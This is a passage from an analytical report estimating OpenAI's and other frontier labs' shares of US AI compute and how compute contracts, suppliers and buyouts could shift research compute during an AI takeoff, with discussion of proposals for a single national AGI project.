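Electric power gives a second measure of OpenAI's share of US AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts. That figure covers only the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power draw of a whole data center at roughly twice as much, or 20 gigawatts. Dividing by 1.3 to remove cooling and similar overheads leaves about 15.4 gigawatts of IT power. The US part would be about 11.1 gigawatts, and OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 17% of that.

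The two results agree partly because they share inputs. Both rely on Epoch AI's chip sales data, and Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's chip count from the same 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's alternative estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, for a share of 14% to 19%.

Uncertainty about OpenAI's own fleet widens the range to 11–25%. If DeepMind was at the top of its range, the largest project's share could have been as high as 30%.

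These figures also assume that all of OpenAI's chips are in the United States. If some are abroad, its share of the compute located in the United States is lower. Counting compute by the owner's nationality instead of by location gives a larger American total, because the five biggest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute, and companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave owned some of the rest. If American companies owned 80% of the world's compute, OpenAI used about 14% to 18% of American-owned compute.

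### How the share has changed since 2024

The largest project's share probably rose in 2025, but not by much. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, which implies that chipmakers had sold about 6.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. If 72% of those were in the United States, the largest project, which was then DeepMind by Epoch AI's medians, used about 9% of the US stock. A year later OpenAI used about 12%. (These shares are lower than those above because they count every chip sold, including chips that were not yet running.)

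Even this increase is uncertain. DeepMind's range for 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents, and at the upper end the largest share would have fallen. By the method based on cloud spending, OpenAI's own share rose only from 10.5% to 11.4%.

Comparing the labs with one another gives a clearer result.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Part of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
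| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 26%, then 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 29%, then 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 14%, then 19% |
| Meta's lab | 248,000 | 996,000 | 17%, then 16% |
| SpaceX's lab (xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 14%, then 10% |
| All five | 1,464,000 | 6,147,000 | 100% |

The five labs' combined share of the US compute stock rose from about 30% to about 43%, but the largest lab's share of the five labs' compute stayed between 28% and 29%. The market was moving compute from other users to frontier labs without concentrating it in one of them.

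If all five had merged at the end of 2025, one project would have had 53% to 71% of running US compute, again assuming that all their chips were in the country. That would have been about three and a half times what OpenAI had alone.

OpenAI's share of running US compute has probably grown again in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that held through 2026, the total stock would grow about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, based on testimony by Greg Brockman, the company's president, who put its compute spending for the year at $50 billion. If its compute grew three- to fourfold, OpenAI would finish the year with about 17% to 30% of running US compute. This range is a projection, since no company has disclosed its year-end capacity.

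Anthropic might overtake OpenAI. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and roughly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third. OpenAI's planned spending for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic gets fewer chips per dollar because it pays unusually high prices for short-term compute, but the gap between the two labs has probably narrowed since 2025. If so, the largest project could have both a bigger share of the country's compute and a smaller lead over its nearest rival.

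### Contracted gigawatts

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the deals Anthropic had signed since October 2025. They cover 14.8 gigawatts, 11 of which Google and Amazon are to supply, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 gigawatts before October 2025.

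Anthropic was running far less. It had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2026, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 0.27 gigawatts. The SpaceX lease added about 0.3 gigawatts at Colossus 1 and perhaps 0.2 at Colossus 2. These additions bring the total to about 2.2 gigawatts by mid-2026, though Anthropic may also have received unreported capacity. The 14.8 gigawatts are nearly seven times that amount.

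OpenAI has signed for even more. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's contracts as of July 1: 10 for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD chips and 10 for custom Broadcom chips. The index lists only 6 gigawatts for Anthropic because it counts only deals that state a figure in gigawatts, which it says understates Anthropic's total.

The 26 and 14.8 gigawatts add up to almost 41, nearly four times the IT power of all AI computing in the United States at the end of 2025. Adding Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts to OpenAI's total could count the same capacity twice, since Oracle's buildings may house chips from the other deals. Much of the 41 gigawatts may also be built late or never. Air Street Press found that operators had installed just under 5% of the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips in the projects it tracks, while about 80% had only been announced.

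If every contract were fulfilled, OpenAI and Anthropic would both be many times their current size. The contracts provide for two very large projects, and each lab can get its capacity without the other failing.

### The case that the market pools compute

A lab with more customers can pay more for chips, and the better models it makes with them can bring in more customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, according to Epoch AI, and passed $47 billion by May. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Universities, startups and other companies have to pay the higher prices or go without the chips.

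Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly this could concentrate compute. Suppose two labs together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The example is deliberately simple, but OpenAI did grow at about that pace in 2024 and 2025.

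Owners of underused chips have rented them out even to rivals. Anthropic's June lease from SpaceX, a competitor, covered about 512,500 H100-equivalents, or 4% to 6% of all the compute running in the United States at the end of 2025. SpaceX provided this compute without selling chips or merging with another company. More labs might rent out their chips if they fell behind.

Lenders push in the same direction, since they prefer to finance chips for leading labs with strong guarantors.

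### The case that it supplies several projects at once

Most of this evidence shows compute going to a few labs, but a government that wanted one project would need it to go to a single lab. In Epoch AI's illustration, an even split would leave each of the two labs with 40%. Once they had outbid most other users, neither could gain much more without taking chips from the other or from Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can pay just as much or already own their chips.

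Long contracts make it difficult for one project to pool a country's AI computing power. A lab that pulled ahead could bid for new data centers and for contracts as they expired, but it couldn't force another financially healthy lab to give up chips that lab had already secured.

Suppliers have reasons to keep several customers. Oracle's investors have worried about its dependence on OpenAI, and a second large tenant would make a default less dangerous. Two labs bidding against each other also pay more than one lab that knows the supplier has no other buyer. Amazon, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, can profit whichever of them wins.

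The companies that finance compute are also spreading their investments across several labs. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $35 billion TPU financing for Anthropic as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for several labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

The record for the largest single site has also passed often from one company to another. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have each held it. A lab that trains at the largest site in the country can't count on still having the largest a year later.

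The evidence so far weighs against a single pool. The five labs' combined share rose by about 12 percentage points in 2025, while the leader's position among them hardly changed. This could still reverse if one lab's revenue grew much faster than the others' for several years, because that lab could then outbid everyone for computing power as old contracts expired.

### Whether suppliers would keep renting to a runaway leader

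A cloud provider without models of its own, such as Oracle or CoreWeave, loses nothing when a customer beats other labs. If one lab pulled far ahead, it would probably be the safest customer and the highest bidder. If the provider eventually limited new business with that lab, the reason would probably be that too much of its income came from one company, or that its lenders objected. Even then, it would have little reason to take back chips the lab was already paying for.

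Independent landlords may also depend on companies that do compete, as Fluidstack depends on Google's backing.

A supplier with its own AI models has to choose between renting out its chips and using them itself. If it continues renting them out, it earns a profit on the rent and a part of the customer's gains through any shares it owns in the customer. If it keeps the chips, its own lab can use them, and it avoids strengthening a company that may take its customers.

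Google's stake in Anthropic illustrates this comparison. Suppose the rented chips would make Anthropic worth $100 billion more. Google can own at most 14.99% of the company unless it waives its own cap, so its shares would gain about $15 billion. If Gemini and Google's other products would lose less than that, Google profits from renting even before counting the rent. If they would lose $50 billion, Google would need $35 billion in profit from the rent to break even, and more if DeepMind had a good use for the chips.

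Much therefore depends on whether the leader grows by taking business from its suppliers. Google would lose little if Anthropic sold mostly to businesses that had never bought AI before, but if Anthropic replaced Google Search, hardly any rent would be high enough to make up for the loss. A takeoff makes that kind of loss more likely, since the leading lab's AI systems might soon compete with almost everything its suppliers sell.

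SpaceX has to make the same comparison, but with fewer restrictions. From early 2027, it can end Anthropic's lease on short notice and reclaim the chips without breaking the contract. But it would then lose Anthropic's fee, which at the full rate would make up about half of SpaceX's revenue. Microsoft and Amazon have weaker AI labs to protect. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it gets a larger share of OpenAI's gains than Google would get of Anthropic's.

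Suppliers' behavior in 2026 suggests that a competitor's ordinary commercial lead does not deter them from supplying it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the second and third quarters, and SpaceX more than doubled the size of the lease during roughly the same period. But SpaceX had spare chips and could still hope to catch up. No supplier has yet had to decide whether to supply a competitor whose lead looked permanent.

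A refusal need not involve breaking a contract. A supplier could decline further orders, install its own lab's chips first or let a lease expire. This would hurt Anthropic because it has yet to receive most of its promised capacity, and Google and Amazon are to provide 74% of the 14.8 gigawatts. OpenAI is less exposed. Of its roughly $710 billion in contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, about 45% is with Oracle and CoreWeave, which have no competing models. (The two percentages use different units, so they are only a rough comparison.)

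### The debate over merging projects

Proposals for a national AI project predate most of these contracts. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It called for multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the program's orders to receive DX, the top priority rating. The recommendation is based on the assumption that private companies would not supply enough compute quickly enough without government help. Labs have since signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which weakens the argument for public money. They weaken the argument for a priority rating less, because competitors still split the chips.

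In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government-led project, perhaps as a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the state. He expected private companies to pay for enormous computing clusters with or without such a project. The main reasons given for a government project are protection against foreign spies and a proper chain of command over superintelligent systems. Rental contracts provide neither, so this argument would apply even if the market pooled compute perfectly.

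Compute matters more in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the world's AI compute and that all five labs combined had 38% to 51%. In the scenario, then, the market raises the leader's share somewhat, but the government causes most of the increase, which fits the evidence from 2025 fairly well.

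Opponents of a merger mostly object to what one dominant project might do or provoke. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would respond to a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence, possibly with sabotage. The argument applies whoever owns the chips, since China could find a private lab with half of America's compute just as threatening. Pooling compute through the market would therefore carry much of the same risk.

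In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought find it unclear how centralizing would affect security and the race with China. They lean against it mainly because it would give a few people too much power. Keeping several projects protects against this only if the projects stay comparable in strength. If rental contracts began to favor one lab heavily, refusing to merge the others into it would not be enough, and a government worried about concentrated power might have to limit how much compute a single lab could rent.

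## How quickly contracts could move computing power during a takeoff

By the end of 2025, after several years of bidding for chips, the largest American project could use roughly 15% to 20% of the computing power running in the country. In a takeoff, it might have only months to get more. A lab can switch its own chips from serving customers to research within days, and Anthropic moved into SpaceX data centers that were already running within about two months. Most other large blocks of chips have taken more than a year to arrive in full.

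### Signing, access and useful work

Signing a contract gives a lab a right to chips that may not exist yet. The lab gets access when the supplier hands over working machines, but the chips do useful work only once the lab has moved its data to them and its software runs properly. Companies usually announce a deal when they sign it, long before most of the chips arrive. OpenAI got its first chips from Amazon as soon as it signed in November 2025, but it expected to wait almost fourteen months for the last ones.

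How long it takes to move data to a site depends on what the site will be used for. To serve customers, it needs little more than the model's weights, which a fast line can carry in about a minute. Researchers also need training data and saved copies of earlier models. If these came to 10 petabytes, a 400-gigabit-per-second line would take about 2.3 days to carry them.

Adapting software can take much longer, probably months for a lab moving its research from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. Sometimes even full access isn't enough. Constantin reported, for example, that SpaceX had trouble with Colossus 1.

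### Oracle's claim that it can reassign chips within hours

If cloud companies could move chips between customers within hours, as Oracle's executives say they can, contracts would be the only real obstacle to pooling. On Oracle's December 2025 earnings call, Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked what it would take to convert a data center from one customer to another if a large customer couldn't pay. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the transfer takes "on the order of hours". He said Oracle can prepare a single machine for another customer in less than an hour, and that AI customers typically have new capacity working in two to three days.

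This is believable for the technical step, because Oracle rents AI companies the same standard cloud that it sells to everyone else and can erase many machines at once. But Magouyrk's example was customers who hand back a few thousand chips and take others somewhere else, while Abilene has about 400,000 chips. Few companies could pay for that many or put them to work in three days.

Thill's question also assumed that the old customer had run out of money. A customer that pays its rent keeps its chips, however quickly Oracle could erase the data on them. Even if the customer defaulted, Oracle might not get the chips back at once, because a supplier generally needs the court's permission to end a contract with a customer that has filed for bankruptcy in the United States. Magouyrk was also reassuring investors about the loss of a large customer, so he had a reason to make the transfer sound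 easy.

If Oracle has free chips, a customer that already uses its cloud can probably start renting them within hours. But in the summer of 2026 Oracle had few free chips, because customers were renting 97.9% of its capacity.

### Six ways to get more research compute

The table ranks a lab's options roughly by delay. Where no public case exists, as with buyouts, the figures are rough estimates.

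| Route | Reaching an agreement | Getting access | Starting useful work | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the lab's own chips from inference to research | Not needed | Minutes to hours | At once to a few days | Less than a week |
| Renting uncommitted chips | Minutes to weeks | Minutes for about 2,000 chips, one to six months for a large block | Two to three days | Days to six months |
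| Taking over a rival's working site | Probably weeks | Up to eight weeks | Days on a familiar type of chip | One to three months |
| Paying another customer to leave | Probably weeks to months | Hours to days | Two to three days | One to four months |
| Waiting out a notice period | Possible during the wait | Three to six months | Two to three days | Three to six months |
| Building a new site | Weeks to months | 14 to 22 months, about four at the fastest | Days to weeks | Four months to two years |

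A lab can free its own chips by serving its customers less. Anthropic doubled some of Claude Code's usage limits on the day it announced the SpaceX lease, and it could cut them just as quickly.

Small numbers of idle chips are also easy to get, but the roughly 2,000 that AWS lets one organization reserve would add only about 0.1% to OpenAI's fleet. Large idle blocks are rare, and "available" capacity can be several months away. Oracle said in the same December call that most of its latest contracts were for capacity it would have in the near term. It raised its revenue forecast only for the fiscal year that began in June 2026, so most of that capacity was probably about six months off. In late November 2026, SpaceX offered about 50,000 H200s for early 2027, which implies a wait of one to four months.

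Anthropic's move into Colossus is the only large takeover of a rival's site so far. According to the filing that Willison quoted, the handover took up to eight weeks, but the length of the negotiations before it is not public. Microsoft and Crusoe took about three weeks to agree on the Abilene site that OpenAI had turned down, which suggests that companies can settle large deals quickly when both sides are keen.

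SpaceX could also take chips back from one tenant and give them to another, or to its own researchers. As of early December 2026, the earliest it can recover the chips in Anthropic's two agreements is early April 2027 for one (four months away) and late May 2027 for the other (almost six months away). From March 2027, the wait falls to the 90-day minimum.

New buildings are the slowest source of computing power. Oracle needed about 14 months after the Stargate announcement to get two buildings at Abilene running, and about 22 months to nearly finish the campus. The fastest large project was Colossus 1, where xAI had its first 100,000 chips running 122 days after starting work in 2024. But xAI used an existing factory, and a lab in a takeoff might not find another with enough power nearby.

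In March 2026 Oracle said it had cut the time between the delivery of a rack of machines and the first revenue from it by 60% in several months. But that is only the last step in opening a new site, which needs many other things at the same time. CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings* quotes Magouyrk's conditions for accepting a contract, which include enough chips and network equipment, construction workers, engineers and capital. A lab that offered to pay double might get the chips sooner but still have to wait for electricians to wire the site.

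### How labs divide compute between research and inference

Cutting inference is the fastest route, but it only helps a lab that runs a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, research got the larger share. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Less than a third went to serving customers, well below the half that Dario Amodei has estimated for the whole industry.

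A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could double its research compute by cutting off every customer, while a lab that already uses two-thirds for research could raise it by only half. Anthropic, which spends more like a research lab, could therefore increase its research compute by a smaller proportion than OpenAI could have in 2025.

Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI may not control the chips on which cloud companies run the labs' models for those companies' own customers. If so, neither lab could move all of its inference. Anthropic pays for this capacity and counts all of the revenue as its own, so part of the "less than a third" may be out of its researchers' reach. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for such capacity and booked only 20% of the revenue.

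Cutting inference also costs money, and the cost is rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If Anthropic halved the compute it uses for customers and its revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $8.5 billion in revenue every three months, based on its third-quarter level. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could probably bear that for a year. The actual loss might be smaller at first, because a lab would start by cutting its least profitable customers and could charge the rest more.

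Research and inference are also getting harder to tell apart. When a researcher has an AI agent write code or run an experiment, the agent's work is itself inference. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI's own use of these agents at the prices it charges customers. In a takeoff, AI would do most of the research, so a lab could switch copies of a model from answering customers to doing research within minutes, using the same chips and software.

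Experiments need more preparation, but most of them can run on scattered chips. The final training runs of released models can't, but Epoch AI found that they took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs' share of the calculations performed could be higher than their share of spending if they use chips more efficiently than experiments do.

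Labs may already have experiments waiting for extra chips. In 2025 a ChinaTalk reader objected to the idea that labs constantly trade off research against deployment. The reader said that labs fix each team's compute budget in advance and that teams queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully busy. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, extra chips could start on that queue as soon as managers raised the budgets.

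### An example with 100 units of compute

Suppose a country has 100 units of running compute and its largest lab uses 20 of them, 8 for research and 12 for inference. Twenty percent is the top of the range for OpenAI's share of American compute at the end of 2025. When a takeoff begins, the lab moves 6 units from inference to research, rents 2 that nobody has reserved, and takes over 5 that other users release.

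| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 8 | + 6 + 2 + 5 | 21 |
| Inference | 12 | − 6 | 6 |
| Lab's total | 20 | + 2 + 5 | 27 |
| Rest of the country | 80 | − 2 − 5 | 73 |
| Largest project's share | 20% | | 27% |

Research compute grows 2.6-fold, while the lab's share of the country's compute rises by only seven percentage points. A government that watched only the share would miss most of the change, because the lab already had nearly half of the new research compute.

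Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's running AI compute is probably outside the five leading labs, but much of it is used to rank advertisements or serve businesses that would not give it up cheaply. It is therefore optimistic to assume that the other 7 units could be obtained within a few months.

The result changes a lot if suppliers refuse, if a rival does the same, or if the lab starts with a different split. Each row of the table changes one thing in the original case. In the last two rows, the lab still moves half of its inference.

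| Case | Research before | Research after | Lab's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8 | 21 | 27% |
| Suppliers won't rent it anything more | 8 | 14 | 20% |
| Suppliers also take back 4 units | 8 | 10 | 16% |
| An equal rival does the same, and they split the 7 units | 8 | 17.5 | 23.5% |
| Even split at the start, like OpenAI's in 2025 | 10 | 22 | 27% |
| 70% research at the start, roughly like Anthropic's in early 2026 | 14 | 24 | 27% |

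If suppliers refuse to rent the lab more chips, it still increases its research compute by 75% with chips it already controls. If they also take chips back, the lab is much worse off because it has to choose between its customers and its researchers. If it keeps 6 units for customers, research gains only 2 units.

A rival's response matters even more for the race between the two labs. If the lab acts alone, it ends up with 2.6 times as much research compute as an equal competitor. If both act, each has 17.5 units and neither gains on the other, but their combined research compute rises from 16 units to 35. AI progress could then speed up a great deal without any pooling.

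The last two rows are closer to the real labs than the original case. A lab that starts with 14 units of research compute ends with 24, a gain of 71%. It ends with more research compute than in any other case, but the increase is much smaller.

### What a takeoff would do to the contracts

During a takeoff, chips would become more valuable to everyone who holds them. The labs already expect this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and understands Anthropic to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that believes that would pay far more than today's rents for research compute and would be very reluctant to release any.

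SpaceX has so far chosen instead to rent out computing power. In November 2026, Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable for the company than developing new AI capabilities (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). He also told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense, since Anthropic and Google were paying billions for such capacity. SpaceX could change its mind if developing AI came to look more profitable than renting.

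SpaceX's contracts would let it take back the computing power it rents out. In June it told regulators that either company could use the 90-day exit "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Such a right normally benefits a tenant when rents fall and a landlord when they rise. Rents would almost certainly rise during a takeoff, so only SpaceX would want to leave.

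The notice period still gives Anthropic some protection. Even once SpaceX has the right to give notice, Anthropic can count on another 90 days of use, whatever the chips are worth. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a takeoff, Anthropic could use the chips throughout a three-month takeoff but would lose them for the last nine months of a one-year takeoff.

#### Breaking a contract

Oracle, Google and Amazon have no such exit from their big contracts, as far as the published terms show, so they would have to break them. Suppose a supplier rents chips to a lab at $5 an hour and a takeoff lifts market rents to $20. The supplier could earn $15 more per chip-hour by renting to someone else, but under the usual American rule it would owe the lab the extra cost of replacing the chips, which is also $15. It would gain by breaking the contract only if using the chips for its own research were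 worth more than $20 per chip-hour to it.

Many cloud contracts limit the supplier's liability. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, caps it at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a year's rent at $5 equals only four months of extra income at $15, so the supplier would profit from breaking the contract from the fifth month. The labs may have negotiated better terms.

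Even full damages would leave most of the lab's loss uncompensated, because courts require proof of lost profits and the lab could hardly prove what it would have earned by winning a takeoff.

A court might order the supplier to keep delivering instead. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, Gulf Oil threatened to cut off Eastern Air Lines' jet fuel because market prices had risen far above the contract price. Gulf kept delivering under an injunction that both companies accepted, and in 1975 a federal court in Florida ordered it to honor the contract. Labs could point to that case, since replacement chips would be as hard to find as replacement fuel was. But data centers provide a complex service, and judges are usually less willing to order a company to perform one than to deliver goods.

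A lab that persuaded a supplier to break a rival's contract would itself risk having to pay the rival damages. In 1984 Texaco bought Getty Oil after Getty had already agreed to a deal with Pennzoil. A Texas jury awarded Pennzoil more than $10 billion the next year, and Texaco settled for $3 billion at the end of 1987, almost four years after it bought Getty. Damages that large could deter a lab, but in a takeoff it might expect to be vastly richer by the time it had to pay.

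#### Buying a contract out

Paying the other customer to leave avoids the lawsuit. No lab is publicly known to have done this for a large block of chips, though Magouyrk says Oracle takes back small blocks "all day, every day" from customers that want capacity elsewhere.

The price of taking over a contract depends on how far rents have risen. Suppose a business is renting 50,000 H200s at $5 an hour each for another two years. Its contract is worth about $3.5 billion more than it costs if the market rent is $9, and about $13.1 billion more if it is $20. The lab would have to pay at least that difference, plus the rent. Anthropic could afford it, but those chips would add only about 4% to the compute it had at the end of 2025.

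The supplier would normally have to agree to the transfer too. If it had borrowed against the old contract, as neoclouds do, its lenders might also have to agree. They should welcome a more creditworthy customer, but getting their consent could take weeks.

Buyouts would work best with companies that find AI compute useful but not vital, such as a retailer that could go back to older software for a year. Another frontier lab would probably refuse any price the buyer could afford, unless it had already given up on winning.

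### Takeoffs of three months, one year and several years

Forecasters disagree widely about how long a takeoff would last, partly because they measure from different starting points. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that superintelligence would arrive about four months after AI surpasses the best human AI researchers. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that automated research could produce a decade of progress in AI algorithms in a year or less.

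Tom Davidson expected a slower takeoff than *AI 2027* in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three months, a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, and a 50% chance that it would take less than three years. The estimate is old, and it covers an earlier and longer stretch of progress than the four months in *AI 2027*, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

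In a three-month takeoff, timing matters almost as much as quantity. Suppose the lab in the original example moves its own 6 units on the first day, gets the 2 rented units after two weeks and gets the 5 released units after two months. It ends with 21 units of computing power for research but averages only 17.3, and its own chips account for 64% of the average gain. Over a full year, the average would be 20.1 units and its own chips would account for half the gain.

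Deliveries a lab arranged before the takeoff could easily matter more than anything it arranged afterward. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If compute grew as fast as spending, a lab with 20 units would reach 27 in about three months without any emergency deals. Spending is only a rough guide to compute because prices change. Still, a lab that happened to have a large site opening in the right month could gain as much as one that had spent those three months looking for spare chips.

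In a one-year takeoff, a lab would have time to buy out other customers, and SpaceX would have time to end a lease and use the chips for something else. Builders could also finish sites that were already well advanced. If compute kept growing as fast as it probably did in 2026, ordinary deliveries would bring the lab's share to 22–30% by the end of the year. A new site would help only if its builder worked nearly as fast as xAI, because one on Abilene's schedule would open after the takeoff ended.

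If the takeoff lasted several years, a lab could order new data centers and train models in them before it ended. The lab's revenue might also grow enough for it to outbid everyone else for new chips. But its rivals would have the same time to build, and they would keep the chips they already had under their largest contracts. If a three-year takeoff began in early 2027, Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would all have more than three years left when it ended.
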